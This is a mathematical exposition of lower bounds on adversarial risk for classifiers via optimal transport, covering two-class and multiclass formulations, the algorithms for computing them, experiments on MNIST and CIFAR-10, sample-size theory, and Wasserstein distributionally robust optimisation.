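Any coupling therefore gives an upper bound on the transport cost, and any admissible potentials give a lower bound. If the two bounds are equal, the coupling and the potentials are both optimal.

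### The cost that measures confusion

In classification, p₀ and p₁ are the distributions of the inputs labelled 0 and 1. Each has total mass 1, so for equally common classes ρ₀ = ½p₀ and ρ₁ = ½p₁. Distance is not the right cost here, because the adversary either can make two inputs coincide or cannot. Bhagoji and colleagues use a cost with only two values:

$$c_\varepsilon(x,x')=\begin{cases}0&\text{if the closed }\varepsilon\text{-balls around }x\text{ and }x'\text{ meet,}\\1&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

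For a norm, the balls meet exactly when x and x′ are at most 2ε apart, since the adversary can then move both to the midpoint. Let D_ε be the optimal transport cost for c_ε. It is the smallest share of pairs that the adversary cannot merge. The theorem is

$$D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)=1-2R_\varepsilon^* ,$$

where R_ε\* is the lowest adversarial risk of any classifier.

For the proof, fix a classifier. Let s₀ be 1 at its certifiable points labelled 0 (those whose whole ε-ball has that label) and 0 elsewhere, and define s₁ in the same way for the label 1. If the balls around x and x′ meet, any point they share has only one label, so s₀(x) and s₁(x′) cannot both be 1. For every pair, then,

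$$s_0(x)+s_1(x')\le1+c_\varepsilon(x,x').$$

An input survives the attack exactly when it sits at a certifiable point with the right label, so the averages of s₀ over class 0 and of s₁ over class 1 add up to 2(1 − R_ε). Averaging the inequality over a coupling π therefore gives

$$R_\varepsilon\ge\tfrac12\big(1-\mathbb{E}_\pi c_\varepsilon\big).$$

Every coupling limits every classifier in this way, and the cheapest coupling gives the strongest limit.

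The potentials come from the same inequality. With g = s₁ and f = 1 − s₀ it reads g − f ≤ c_ε, so each classifier supplies admissible potentials, and their value is 1 − 2R_ε. What remains is to go back from potentials to a classifier:

1. Since the cost is always 0 or 1, one can shift and cap any potentials so that they lie between 0 and 1, without lowering their value.
2. Pick a threshold t, and replace f and g by 1 where they exceed t and by 0 elsewhere. The new functions are still admissible, because g is at most f wherever the cost is 0. The old value is the average of the new values over all t, much as in the coarea formula, so some t does at least as well.
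3. Answer 1 at every point within ε of an input where g is 1, and answer 0 everywhere else. The inputs where g is 1 are then safe. An input where f is 0 has cost 1 to each of them, so its ball avoids theirs and contains only the label 0.

The resulting classifier has a risk of at most (1 − v)/2, where v is the value of the potentials. By duality, we can choose potentials that bring v as close to D_ε as we like, which proves the theorem.

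When one class is more common, part of it must stay unmatched. Kim and Kwon treat this case as optimal partial transport. The lowest risk is the largest mass of class 0 that one can pair with an equal mass of class 1 within a distance of 2ε. For the 60–40 bell curves at ε = 0.5, this mass is 29.5% of the data, which equals the error found earlier from the balance condition.

### Six points

Suppose six inputs lie on a line, each with probability 1/6. Those at 0, 3 and 6 have label 0, and those at 1.5, 4.5 and 9 have label 1. With ε = 1, inputs of opposite classes conflict if they are at most 2 apart. In *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) connect each conflicting pair to form a conflict graph. Here the graph is a chain, 0 – 1.5 – 3 – 4.5 – 6, and the input at 9 is not connected to any other.

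An optimal coupling pairs as many inputs as possible along the lines of the graph, using each input once. Only two of the inputs labelled 1 have conflicts, so at most two pairs can be formed this way, for instance 0 with 1.5 and 3 with 4.5. The remaining inputs, 6 and 9, form a pair with cost 1. The transport cost is therefore 1/3, and the lowest adversarial risk is (1 − 1/3)/2 = 1/3, or two inputs out of six.

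A cut at 7.5, with label 0 to its left, achieves this. It misclassifies the 1s at 1.5 and 4.5 but classifies the other four points correctly even under attack. Its potentials are g = 1 only at 9 and f = 0 at all three 0s. Their value is 1/3, which equals the transport cost. A rule that copies the label of the nearest of the six points makes no errors without an adversary but gets five of the six wrong under attack.

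In a finite problem with equally likely inputs, the theorem is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem about graphs whose vertices form two groups, with lines only between the groups. In such a graph, the largest number of lines with no shared endpoints equals the smallest number of vertices that together touch every line. A classifier must err under attack on at least one of the two inputs joined by each conflict line, so the inputs it gets wrong must together touch every line. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), who extend the conflict graph to more than two classes, explain that with two classes this structure is why randomising gains nothing and why an optimal classifier for a finite sample is easy to compute.

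### From the bell curves to Gaussian data in any dimension

For the two bell curves at ε = 0.5, the adversary can shift every 0 to the right by 0.5 and every 1 to the left by 0.5. The means are then −0.5 and 0.5. Now pair 0s and 1s that land on the same point, as far as the densities allow. The overlap of the shifted densities is 2Q(0.5) = 0.617, and the remaining 0.383 costs 1 per unit, so D₀.₅ is at most 0.383. (This remainder is the total variation distance between the shifted distributions, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set.)

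The cut at 0 gives the potentials. With this cut, the 1s above 0.5, which are 69.15% of their class, are classified correctly under every allowed perturbation, while the 0s above −0.5, which are 30.85% of theirs, can be misclassified. The difference is again 0.383, so this is exactly the transport cost, and the lowest adversarial risk is (1 − 0.383)/2 = 30.9%.

The optimal plan for squared distance moves every 0 by 2, since the second curve is the first one shifted by 2. With the threshold cost, that plan is the worst possible, because every pair is more than 1 apart and so has cost 1. The optimal coupling for the threshold cost puts the points in 62% of the pairs within 1 of each other, and the distance between the points in the other pairs doesn't matter.

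Bhagoji and colleagues extend the calculation to d dimensions. The classes are equally common and normally distributed, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The lowest adversarial risk is Q(α\*), where

$$\alpha^*=\min_{\|z\|\le\varepsilon}\sqrt{(\mu-z)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z)} .$$

This is a convex programme, so standard software solves it reliably. The adversary subtracts the vector z from every input of the class with mean μ and adds it to every input of the other class. This brings the means as close together as the budget permits, measured relative to the spread of the data. Pairing the shifted inputs where they coincide gives an upper bound on the transport cost, and a linear classifier with weights Σ⁻¹(μ − z) gives a lower bound. The two bounds are equal by convex duality, so no curved boundary can do better than this linear classifier.

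The best attack depends on both the adversary's norm and the shape of the data. Suppose there are 101 independent features, each with variance 1. One is strong, with class means ±1, and the other 100 are weak, with class means ±0.1. With a budget of 0.1 in the maximum norm, the adversary can shift every feature by 0.1, which moves the class means of the weak features to 0 and those of the strong feature to ±0.9.

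| Classifier | Error without attack | Error at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier, using all 101 features | 7.9% | 26.2% |
| Best robust classifier, using only the strong feature | 15.9% | 18.4% |

Here robustness doubles the ordinary error. The restriction to straight boundaries does not cause this, because linear classifiers are optimal in both columns. With a Euclidean budget, robustness would not increase the ordinary error, because the norm would match the covariance and the same classifier would be optimal at every budget up to the point where the classes merge.

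### Couplings for other distributions

Pydi and Jog gave a shorter proof of the two-class theorem. They start from a result of Volker Strassen, which in this setting reads

$$D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)=\sup_{A\text{ closed}}\big\{p_1(A)-p_0(A^{2\varepsilon})\big\}.$$

The 1s in A can be paired at zero cost only with 0s within 2ε of A, so any surplus of 1s adds to the transport cost. Pydi and Jog then show that expanding a set once by 2ε gives the same supremum as the classifier's problem, in which the adversary moves inputs of both classes by ε.

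Explicit couplings are also known for distributions that are not shifted copies of each other, including uniform, triangular and normal distributions with unequal variances. For example, suppose both classes are normally distributed with mean 0, and the standard deviation is 1 for class 0 and 2 for class 1. The best classifier predicts class 1 outside an interval from −m to m. At ε = 0, the best m is 1.36 and the error is 33.9%. At ε = 0.5, the best m is 2.35 and the error is 45.5%. Keeping m at 1.36 would give an error of 51.9% under attack, which is worse than random guessing.

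To prove that 45.5% is optimal, Pydi and Jog divide the line into five intervals for each class. In the two tails, they move the 0s outwards by 2ε, where the wider distribution of 1s has enough mass to match them. In the centre, they match the 1s with 0s at the same place. In the two zones between, they match 1s to 0s in order from left to right, with no pair more than 2ε apart. The transport cost of the leftover mass equals the value given by the potentials from the classifier.

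Ordinary transport distances give weaker bounds. If W is the lowest average distance between paired inputs, then the lowest risk is at least ½(1 − W/(2ε)). For the bell curves W is 2, so this bound is zero or negative for every ε up to 1, where the true lowest risk reaches 50%. Pydi and Jog found such bounds often too loose to use, so they worked with the threshold cost directly.

An optimal coupling also describes an attack in which the adversary moves both members of each matched pair to a common point. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses optimal transport to derive formulas for the lowest error under attack, and on that basis suggests training normally on adversarially altered data instead of training adversarially on normal data.

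### The 2019 experiments

Bhagoji and colleagues applied their theorem to MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They used classes 3 and 7 from each dataset, which are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. With 2,000 training images per class, they computed the distances between all four million pairs of images from opposite classes. They gave each pair a cost of 0 if its distance was at most 2ε and 1 otherwise, then used a standard assignment algorithm to find the matching with the lowest total cost.

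For comparison, they trained networks adversarially and attacked them on the same images by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes an image to raise the loss and then projects it back into the ε-ball. A stronger attack might have found more errors, so the measured error is a lower bound on each network's adversarial risk.

| Data set | Network | Accuracy without attack | Euclidean budget beyond which training failed to converge |
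|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3-layer convolutional | 99.9% | 3.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3-layer convolutional | 99.9% | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 97% | 1.5 |

Even where training converged, the networks made more errors than the bound requires, and the gap widened as the budget grew. The gap was most pronounced on CIFAR-10, where training broke down at the smallest budget. A lack of room between the training images cannot explain that failure, because the bound reaches 50% only at a much larger Euclidean budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two data sets, which means its two classes are farther apart.

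In the maximum norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the bound for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was zero at nearly every budget tested, but jumped to 50% at ε = 0.5, where the adversary can turn any image into uniform grey. Adversarial training was effective up to 0.4 on MNIST and 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST. For CIFAR-10 the bound stayed at zero up to about 0.2, while the defences of the time had shown robustness only up to 0.1. Training methods have improved since 2019, so the network results are now mainly of historical interest, but the bounds still hold because they depend only on the images and the budget.

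### What a bound of zero means

The computed bound is zero whenever no image of one class lies within 2ε of an image of the other. In that case, a rule that copies the label of the nearest training image classifies every training image correctly even after an attack moves it by up to ε, because the original image is still nearer than any image of the other class. This rule only memorises the training set, so it may do badly on new images. But when the bound is zero, a network's errors on attacked training images must come from the network or its training rather than from images of different classes being too close together.

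The lowest possible adversarial risk for the population can be far higher than the bound computed from a sample. If we add 3,071 coordinates of pure noise with variance 1 to the two bell curves, each input has as many entries as a CIFAR-10 image. In the Euclidean norm, the lowest adversarial risk is still 30.9% at ε = 0.5 and 50% for ε ≥ 1. But two random inputs are about 78 apart, and in a sample of 2,000 per class, even the closest pair from opposite classes is almost certainly more than 70 apart. The sample's bound is therefore zero for ε up to at least 35.

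A sample can also overestimate the lowest possible risk. If one draws a single 0 and a single 1 from the original bell curves and they lie within 1 of each other, the sample's lowest risk at ε = 0.5 is 50%, well above the true 30.9%. A single sample therefore doesn't guarantee a valid lower bound. On average, however, the sample's value cannot exceed the population's, because the best classifier for the population is also a candidate for every sample, and its average risk across samples is its true risk.

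Pydi and Jog met the same problem with classes 3 and 5. For CIFAR-10, their bound was zero up to a maximum-norm budget of 40/255, five times the usual 8/255. They then replaced every image with a cloud of Gaussian noise centred on it, as some engineers do to enlarge a training set, and combined the matching of images with the Gaussian coupling. At a Euclidean budget of 3, the bound for CIFAR-10 rose from zero to 25%. But these images were very noisy, with a standard deviation of half the average distance between images of the two classes. Two clouds with centres that far apart are a rescaled copy of the bell curves, and their lowest possible error is 15.9% before any attack, so much of the 25% probably comes from the noise.

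### Bounds for the loss that networks minimise

If v is the probability given to the right label, the cross-entropy loss −ln v is always at least 1 − v, so a lower bound on the 0-1 loss is also a lower bound on cross-entropy, but a weak one. Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) compute the exact minimum cross-entropy for two classes. For the bell curves at ε = 0.5, this minimum is about 0.58, while the bound from the 0-1 loss is 0.31 and a classifier that always answers 50–50 has a loss of 0.69. The optimal cut stays at 0, but the classifier becomes less confident. At x = 1, it gives class 1 a probability of 88% without an adversary and 73% with one.

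For a finite sample, the problem is to choose, for each input, the probability q that the classifier guarantees to the correct label under attack. The probabilities of two conflicting inputs can add up to at most 1. Minimising the average cross-entropy loss, −ln q, under these constraints is a convex problem on the conflict graph. In the example with six points, the optimum gives 0.6 to each of the three 0s, 0.4 to each of the two 1s that conflict with them, and 1 to the isolated 1. Under the 0-1 loss, the cut at 7.5 guaranteed those two 1s a probability of 0, whereas cross-entropy makes the classifier divide the probability between the two labels.

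Their algorithm solves the problem for two classes of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10 in tens of seconds. They found that adversarially trained networks came closer to the optimum in cross-entropy than in 0-1 loss, so the choice of loss accounts for only part of the gap found in 2019. Changing the network's architecture helped, but changing its activation functions made almost no difference. At some budgets, training on the optimal probabilities instead of the hard labels improved performance on both the training data and new data.

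*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) gives sharp bounds for cross-entropy and other convex losses with any number of classes. Like the earlier bounds, these hold for neural networks.

Dai and colleagues compared lower bounds on the error for all ten classes with the errors of the best certified networks on a public leaderboard in 2023. The best network had an error of 27% on MNIST at a Euclidean budget of 1.52, and 60% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 1. The bound was zero in both cases. Part of this difference may reflect the difficulty of generalising to new images, because they computed the bounds from training images, while leaderboards normally score networks on test images.

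## Optimal transport with many classes and with finite data

With two classes, an adversary confuses a classifier by moving one input of each class to the same point. With ten classes, an adversary can move up to ten inputs, each from a different class, to the same point, and the classifier can classify only one of them correctly.

Bounds that consider only two classes at a time can be weak when the ε-balls of more than two classes overlap. Suppose each of ten equally common classes has a single input and all ten ε-balls share a point. The adversary can move every input to that point, so every classifier has an error of at least 90%. A pairwise argument uses only the fact that when the balls of two inputs from different classes meet, the classifier's guaranteed probabilities of labelling them correctly add up to at most 1. A guarantee of ½ for every input satisfies all 45 of these constraints,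 so they can't prove a lower bound above 50%.

### Removing the learner

García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, turned the problem with K classes into one for the adversary alone. Let ρ₁, …, ρ_K be the class distributions, each with a total mass equal to its class's share of the data. An attack moves each ρᵢ to a new distribution ρ̃ᵢ, and no mass travels further than ε. If the classifier gives label i the probability fᵢ(x) at x, the largest share of inputs it can get right under attack is

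$$1-R_\varepsilon^*=\sup_f\ \inf_{\tilde\rho}\ \sum_{i=1}^K\int f_i\,d\tilde\rho_i .$$

The learner disappears from this expression in three steps:

1. Let the adversary move first. A learner who can see the attack does at least as well as one who can't, so this could raise the value. García Trillos and colleagues prove that it doesn't.
2. Fix an attack and find the learner's best reply. At each location, the learner should choose the class with the most mass there. The share of right answers is then the integral of the pointwise maximum of ρ̃₁, …, ρ̃_K.
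3. Write that maximum as the smallest distribution λ that covers every ρ̃ᵢ, meaning that λ has at least as much mass as ρ̃ᵢ in every region.

If |λ| is the total mass of λ, this leaves

$$1-R_\varepsilon^*=\min_{\lambda,\,\tilde\rho}\big\{|\lambda|:\ \lambda\ge\tilde\rho_i\ \text{for every } i\big\}.$$

García Trillos and colleagues call this a generalised barycenter problem. The classical problem is to find a single distribution that is as close as possible, in the optimal transport sense, to K given distributions of equal mass. Here the masses can differ, and each class only has to lie below λ. The adversary tries to make the classes overlap so much that a small λ covers them all.

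### Sorting the data into groups

At any location, λ splits into layers according to which classes overlap. Suppose an attack puts masses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from classes 1, 2 and 3 on one point. All three classes share a layer of 0.2, classes 1 and 2 share another 0.1, and the remaining 0.2 comes from class 1 alone. The layers add up to 0.5, the largest of the three masses.

Each layer belongs to a set A of classes, and every bit of mass in it comes from one input of each class in A. A coupling π_A records which inputs the adversary brings together. In these terms the problem is

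$$1-R_\varepsilon^*=\min_{\{\pi_A\}}\ \sum_A|\pi_A|\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_{A\ni i}(\pi_A)_i=\rho_i\ \text{ for every class } i,$$

where (π_A)ᵢ is the distribution of the class-i inputs in π_A, and π_A may only combine inputs whose ε-balls share a point. This is multimarginal optimal transport. Ordinary transport prescribes two distributions, or marginals, and here there is one for each class. To obtain a single coupling instead of one for each set A, García Trillos and colleagues add a placeholder that fills the empty places in groups with fewer than K inputs.

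For a finite sample, the adversary sorts the data into groups that contain at most one input per class, and may split an input's mass among several groups. The classifier gets one input right in each group, so the adversary wants as few groups as possible. The six points on a line from the two-class case form two pairs and two single points, so the classifier gets four of the six inputs right and the lowest risk is 1/3, as before.

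In the dual problem, the learner chooses potentials gᵢ(x), the probabilities that the classifier guarantees for the right label of each input. The learner maximises their average, subject to the guarantees within any possible group adding up to at most 1. The corresponding classifier gives label i, at each point, the highest guarantee of any class-i input within ε. These values add up to at most 1 because the inputs they come from all have that point in their balls and so form a possible group. Any probability left over can go to any label.

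Any valid set of groups gives a lower bound on the risk, and any valid guarantees give an upper bound.

### Three points, with and without a common point

García Trillos and colleagues solve the case of three classes with one input each. If the inputs are the corners of an equilateral triangle with side length 2 in the Euclidean norm, the balls of radius ε around them meet in pairs from ε = 1 but have no point common to all three until ε reaches 2/√3, or about 1.155.

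Suppose three classes have shares of 40%, 35% and 25%. If the three balls share a point, the adversary moves all the data there. The learner's best reply is to always choose the most common class, which gives an error of 60%. If the balls meet only in pairs, the adversary splits each input between two meeting points. Classes 1 and 2 each contribute 25% of the total data to one point, classes 1 and 3 each contribute 15% to another, and classes 2 and 3 each contribute 10% to the third. The two classes at each meeting point are equally common, so the error is 50%. The learner attains this value by guaranteeing that every input is classified correctly with probability ½.

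| Class shares | Best bound from one pair of classes | Lowest risk, balls meet in pairs | Lowest risk, balls share a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 33.3% | 50% | 66.7% |
| 40%, 35%, 25% | 35% | 50% | 60% |
| 60%, 25%, 15% | 25% | 40% | 40% |

In the last row, a common point makes no difference. Class 1 outnumbers classes 2 and 3 together, so the adversary can already match every input of the smaller classes with part of class 1. Merging classes 2 and 3 with each other would leave more of class 1 unmatched and correctly classified. The best attack therefore depends on the relative sizes of the classes as well as on where the inputs lie.

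In the maximum norm, the third column never applies, because the balls are boxes with parallel sides. If every two of these boxes intersect, then all of them share a point.

### Two algorithms that leave out large groups

With K classes and n inputs in each, there are (n + 1)^K − 1 possible groups. For ten classes of 100 images, that is about 10²⁰. Standard algorithms for multimarginal transport are difficult to use with more than four classes, and García Trillos and colleagues used only four in their 2022 experiments.

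In *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (2024), García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues reduce the number of groups in two ways. First, they list only groups of inputs whose balls of radius ε share a point, building each group from smaller ones that meet the same condition. Few groups meet it when ε is small. Second, they ignore groups with more than L inputs. For ten classes of 100 images and L = 3, this leaves at most about 120 million groups.

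Their first algorithm is a linear programme. It assigns a weight to each group and minimises the total weight, while requiring the weights of the groups that contain a given input to add up to that input's mass. The second uses the Sinkhorn method, which adds an entropy term of strength η to the objective. The weight of each group then has an explicit form,

$$\pi_A(x_A)=\exp\Big(\frac1\eta\Big(\sum_{i\in A}g_i(x_i)-1\Big)\Big),$$

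so the algorithm only has to find one number gᵢ(x) for each input. It repeatedly picks the class whose weights fit the data worst and corrects them. If an input has a mass of 0.01 but its groups have a total weight of 0.02, the algorithm lowers its g by η ln 2, which halves the weight of every group that contains it. A final rounding step cuts any remaining excess and adds missing mass as groups of one.

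Both algorithms still give valid lower bounds on the risk because their output describes an attack that the adversary could carry out. Leaving out large groups takes options away from the adversary, which can only raise the total weight and lower the computed risk. The entropy term has the same effect because it moves the solution away from the best grouping. Without the rounding step, the weights match the data only approximately, so the Sinkhorn bound holds only up to a small error.

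García Trillos and colleagues bound the loss from truncation. If λ_A is the layer that belongs to the set A in an optimal attack, the computed risk is too low by at most

$$\sum_{|A|>L}\Big(\frac{|A|}{L}-1\Big)|\lambda_A| .$$

The proof replaces each group of more than L inputs with all its subgroups of size L, in equal proportions. For three equally frequent classes that share a point and L = 2, the formula gives (3/2 − 1) × 1/3 = 1/6, which is the difference between the 66.7% bound from triples and the 50% bound from pairs. With groups of at most L inputs, the lower bound on the risk cannot exceed 1 − 1/L, which is 50% for pairs and 66.7% for triples.

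Larger groups don't steadily become more important as the budget ε grows. In one of their examples, six inputs from three classes form a small triangle inside a larger one. For ε between 0.58 and 1.01, the best attack merges the three inner points and leaves the outer ones alone, which makes four groups and a risk of 1/3. Just above 1.01, it pairs each inner point with an outer one, which makes three groups and a risk of 1/2.

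### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

For the main experiments, García Trillos and colleagues took 100 images from each of the ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and computed bounds with pairs only and with triples, in both the Euclidean and the maximum norm. The two sets of bounds were nearly identical for risks below 30%. On a smaller sample of four classes with 50 images each, they could also solve the problem without truncation. Pairs alone gave the full value in almost every case up to a risk of about 30%. Above that the values began to differ, especially in the maximum norm. Part of the reason may be that balls in that norm are boxes, so three images that conflict in pairs always form a usable triple.

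Both algorithms were fast at small budgets, because few images of different classes were close enough to form a group. The number of groups grew rapidly with the budget ε, and García Trillos and colleagues had to cut short the linear programme that included triples. The Sinkhorn method still ran at budgets where the linear programme was impractical, and its bounds were always somewhat lower than the linear programme's but close to them. Ignoring constants, limiting groups to three images reduces the worst-case estimates for this sample from 10⁶⁰ to 10¹⁸ steps for the linear programme and from 10²⁰ to 10⁶ for the Sinkhorn method. Reducing η brings the Sinkhorn bound closer to the exact value, but the calculation becomes numerically unstable when η is below about 0.01.

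García Trillos and colleagues regard a lowest possible risk of 20% as already extremely large, and as a sign that one should train with a smaller budget. However, the budget at which the bound reaches 20% depends on the sample size. The bound rises on average as one adds images, so 100 images per class tend to give a lower bound than the thousands in the full training sets. Even with more images, Dai and colleagues found bounds of zero at budgets where the best certified networks already made many errors. Large groups therefore probably matter only at budgets well beyond those that networks can currently withstand.

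Dai and colleagues had independently arrived at an equivalent problem in 2023, starting from the learner's side. They extended the conflict graph to a hypergraph, in which an edge can join more than two inputs. Each edge joins inputs of different classes whose balls share a point, and the probabilities that the classifier guarantees for those inputs can add up to at most 1. The learner's problem under these constraints is the dual of the linear programme over groups. Ignoring large edges, which removes constraints on the learner, therefore gives the same lower bound as ignoring large groups, which removes options from the adversary. García Trillos and colleagues note that Dai and colleagues also explored truncation but did not develop an algorithm tailored to the problem.

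### How the risk varies from sample to sample

A bound computed from a random sample is itself random, and Kim and Kwon determine its distribution for large samples. They first have to soften the budget, because under a strict budget a tiny shift in the data can change the risk abruptly. In their example, three equally common classes have one input each, at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and distance is the sum of the absolute differences in coordinates. At ε = 1, the three balls of radius ε around the inputs share only the origin, and the lowest risk is 2/3. If the third input moves even slightly to the left, its ball no longer meets the others, and the lowest risk drops to 1/3.

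Their softened adversary can move an input any distance d, but a penalty such as (d/ε)^p, with p > 1, is subtracted from the expected loss. A successful attack raises the 0-1 loss by at most 1, so the adversary gains nothing by moving an input further than ε. It is therefore never stronger than an adversary with a strict budget of ε. As p grows, the penalty approaches the strict budget.

Let R(ρⁿ) be the lowest risk for a random sample of n labelled inputs, and let g be the optimal potentials for the whole population. If g is unique, Kim and Kwon prove that

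$$\sqrt n\,\big(R(\rho^n)-\mathbb E\,R(\rho^n)\big)\ \longrightarrow\ \mathcal N\big(0,\ \operatorname{Var}g_Y(X)\big),$$

where (X, Y) is a random labelled input. The potentials lie between 0 and 1, so the variance is at most ¼. For a sample of 1,000, the standard deviation of the lowest risk is therefore at most about 1.6 percentage points, in any dimension.

The result resembles the ordinary central limit theorem for an average. If the potentials were fixed, the sample's risk would be 1 minus the average of g over the sample. Each sample has its own optimal potentials, but these converge to g as the sample grows. Kim and Kwon show that replacing one data point changes the resulting discrepancy so little that the discrepancy does not affect the limit.

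Without uniqueness the theorem can fail. Suppose two classes are equally common and every input is identical. The best classifier for a sample always chooses the more frequent label, so with n₀ and n₁ inputs of each class the risk is

$$\frac12-\frac{|n_1-n_0|}{2n}.$$

The difference n₁ − n₀ is approximately normal, but its absolute value is not, so the limit is not normal. The potentials are not unique here, since one can guarantee any probability a to the first class and 1 − a to the second. The variance in the theorem would therefore depend on a, ranging from 0 to ¼.

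### Uniqueness and partial transport

For two classes, Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness by way of optimal partial transport, in which some mass may stay where it is. The lowest risk is

$$R=\max_\pi\int\big(1-c_{12}(x_1,x_2)\big)\,d\pi(x_1,x_2),$$

where π pairs inputs of the two classes and can leave some unpaired, and c₁₂ is the lowest total cost of bringing a pair together. Each pair produces one error and costs c₁₂, so the adversary pairs inputs only if c₁₂ is below 1. With the cost (d/ε)^p and the Euclidean norm, the inputs meet at their midpoint, and they can be at most 2^{1−1/p}ε apart. This is 1.41ε for p = 2 and 1.87ε for p = 10, and it approaches the familiar 2ε as p grows.

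An input that the adversary leaves unpaired has a guarantee of 1, which fixes the constant a that was free in the example with identical inputs. Kim and Kwon prove that the potentials are unique if each class has a density and a connected support and the adversary leaves some mass unpaired. If the adversary pairs everything, one can still raise one potential and lower the other by the same constant. With three or more classes, they prove that the optimal attack is unique but do not prove that the potentials are, so the central limit theorem includes uniqueness of the potentials as an assumption.

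### Smoothing and sample size

The theorem describes how R(ρⁿ) varies around its own average, which is generally below the population's lowest risk, but it doesn't give the size of that gap. To get a theorem centred on a population value, Kim and Kwon add random noise, such as Gaussian noise, to both the sample and the population. The noise smooths the potentials enough for standard results about empirical averages to apply. If the data don't have heavy tails and the potentials for the population with noise are unique, then √n times the difference between the sample and population risks, both computed with noise, has a normal limit centred at zero.

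The result applies to the blurred data, whose lowest risk can differ from that of the original data. Pydi and Jog used noisy versions of CIFAR-10 images to show how much noise alone can contribute to a bound. Blurring also replaces a finite set of images with a continuous distribution, so the linear programme no longer applies directly.

Kim and Kwon also bound how much worse the best robust classifier for a sample is than the best one for the population, when both face the adversary on new data. The expected excess risk is at most a constant times

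$$\begin{cases}n^{-1/2}&\text{in one dimension,}\\ n^{-1/2}\sqrt{\ln(1+n)}&\text{in two dimensions,}\\ n^{-1/d}&\text{in } d\ge3 \text{ dimensions,}\end{cases}$$

provided that the data have a finite third moment. The constant depends on how quickly the potentials can change, which for the cost (d/ε)^p is a rate of about p/ε. Smaller budgets and costs closer to a strict budget therefore weaken the guarantee.

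Halving this bound takes four times as much data in one dimension and about a thousand times as much in ten. For the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the factor is about 10⁹²⁵. If the data are bounded and concentrate near a set of lower dimension, a similar bound holds with roughly that dimension in the exponent, but even at 20 dimensions the factor is about a million. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that learning requires this much data. They also apply to a learner that can choose any classifier. Hanneke and Shaeiri's sample sizes, which apply to a fixed family of classifiers, depend on the complexity of the family and not directly on the dimension of the inputs.

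## An adversary that shifts the whole data distribution

Kim and Kwon replaced the limit on how far the adversary can move data with a penalty for distance. Their adversary is one of many that can replace the whole data distribution μ with a nearby distribution μ̃. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the classifier with the lowest expected loss under the worst such replacement.

García Trillos and Jacobs describe two ways to keep μ̃ close to μ. The constrained form sets a limit ε on some distance D between the distributions:

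$$\min_{f}\ \sup_{D(\mu,\tilde\mu)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(\tilde x,y)\sim\tilde\mu}\,\ell\big(f(\tilde x),y\big).$$

In the penalised form, the adversary may choose any distribution but has to pay a cost C for it:

$$\min_{f}\ \sup_{\tilde\mu}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{(\tilde x,y)\sim\tilde\mu}\,\ell\big(f(\tilde x),y\big)-C(\mu,\tilde\mu)\Big\}.$$

The usual choice for D is a Wasserstein distance, which is an optimal transport cost based on a power p of the distance:

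$$W_p(\mu,\tilde\mu)=\inf_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\|\tilde x-x\|^p\big)^{1/p}.$$

The couplings π pair inputs x from μ with attacked inputs x̃ from μ̃ that have the same label. Under the best coupling, W₁ is the average distance moved and W₂ is the root mean square distance. The infinity-Wasserstein distance W_∞ is the greatest distance any mass has to move.

### Pointwise attacks as a special case

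With W_∞, constrained DRO is ordinary adversarial training. To prove this, we fix a classifier and compare the worst expected loss over all distributions within W_∞ distance ε of the data distribution with the adversarial risk R_ε.

Suppose first that W_∞(μ, μ̃) is at most ε. Some coupling then moves every input by at most ε, so the loss at each x̃ is no higher than the worst loss in the ε-ball around the original x. Averaging over the data shows that the expected loss under μ̃ is at most R_ε.

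Conversely, the adversary can move every input to the worst point in its own ball. No input moves further than ε, so the resulting distribution is allowed, and its expected loss is R_ε. (If a ball has no worst point, the adversary can get arbitrarily close to the supremum.) The two quantities are therefore equal for every classifier.

### A budget per input and an average budget

For finite p, the limit applies only to an average, so the adversary can move some inputs farther by moving others less. Suppose 100 inputs must each move 2.5 before the classifier gets them wrong. An adversary that can move each input by at most 0.5 cannot cause any errors. Under a W₂ limit of 0.5, the squared distances may add up to 100 × 0.25 = 25. Moving one input by 2.5 uses 6.25 of that total, so the adversary can cause four errors if it leaves the other 96 inputs alone. Under a W₁ limit of 0.5, the distances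 may add up to 100 × 0.5 = 50, which allows 20 errors.

The difference is large for the two bell curves as well. With the cut at 0 and a W₂ budget of 0.5, the best attack moves every correctly classified input within 1.25 of the cut to just across it and leaves the rest in place. This raises the error to 59.7%, which is worse than the 50% error of a constant classifier. When the same budget limits how far each input can move, the error is 30.9%.

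Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, work out the best attack for small budgets. If the loss is smooth enough and g(x) is the dual norm of its gradient at x, the worst expected loss rises by approximately

$$\varepsilon\,\big(\mathbb{E}\,g(x)^q\big)^{1/q},\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1 .$$

Take two equally likely inputs with g = 1 and g = 3. An adversary with a per-input budget moves both by ε, and the average loss rises by 2ε. With a W₂ budget, the best attack moves them by 0.45ε and 1.34ε, and the average loss rises by 2.24ε.

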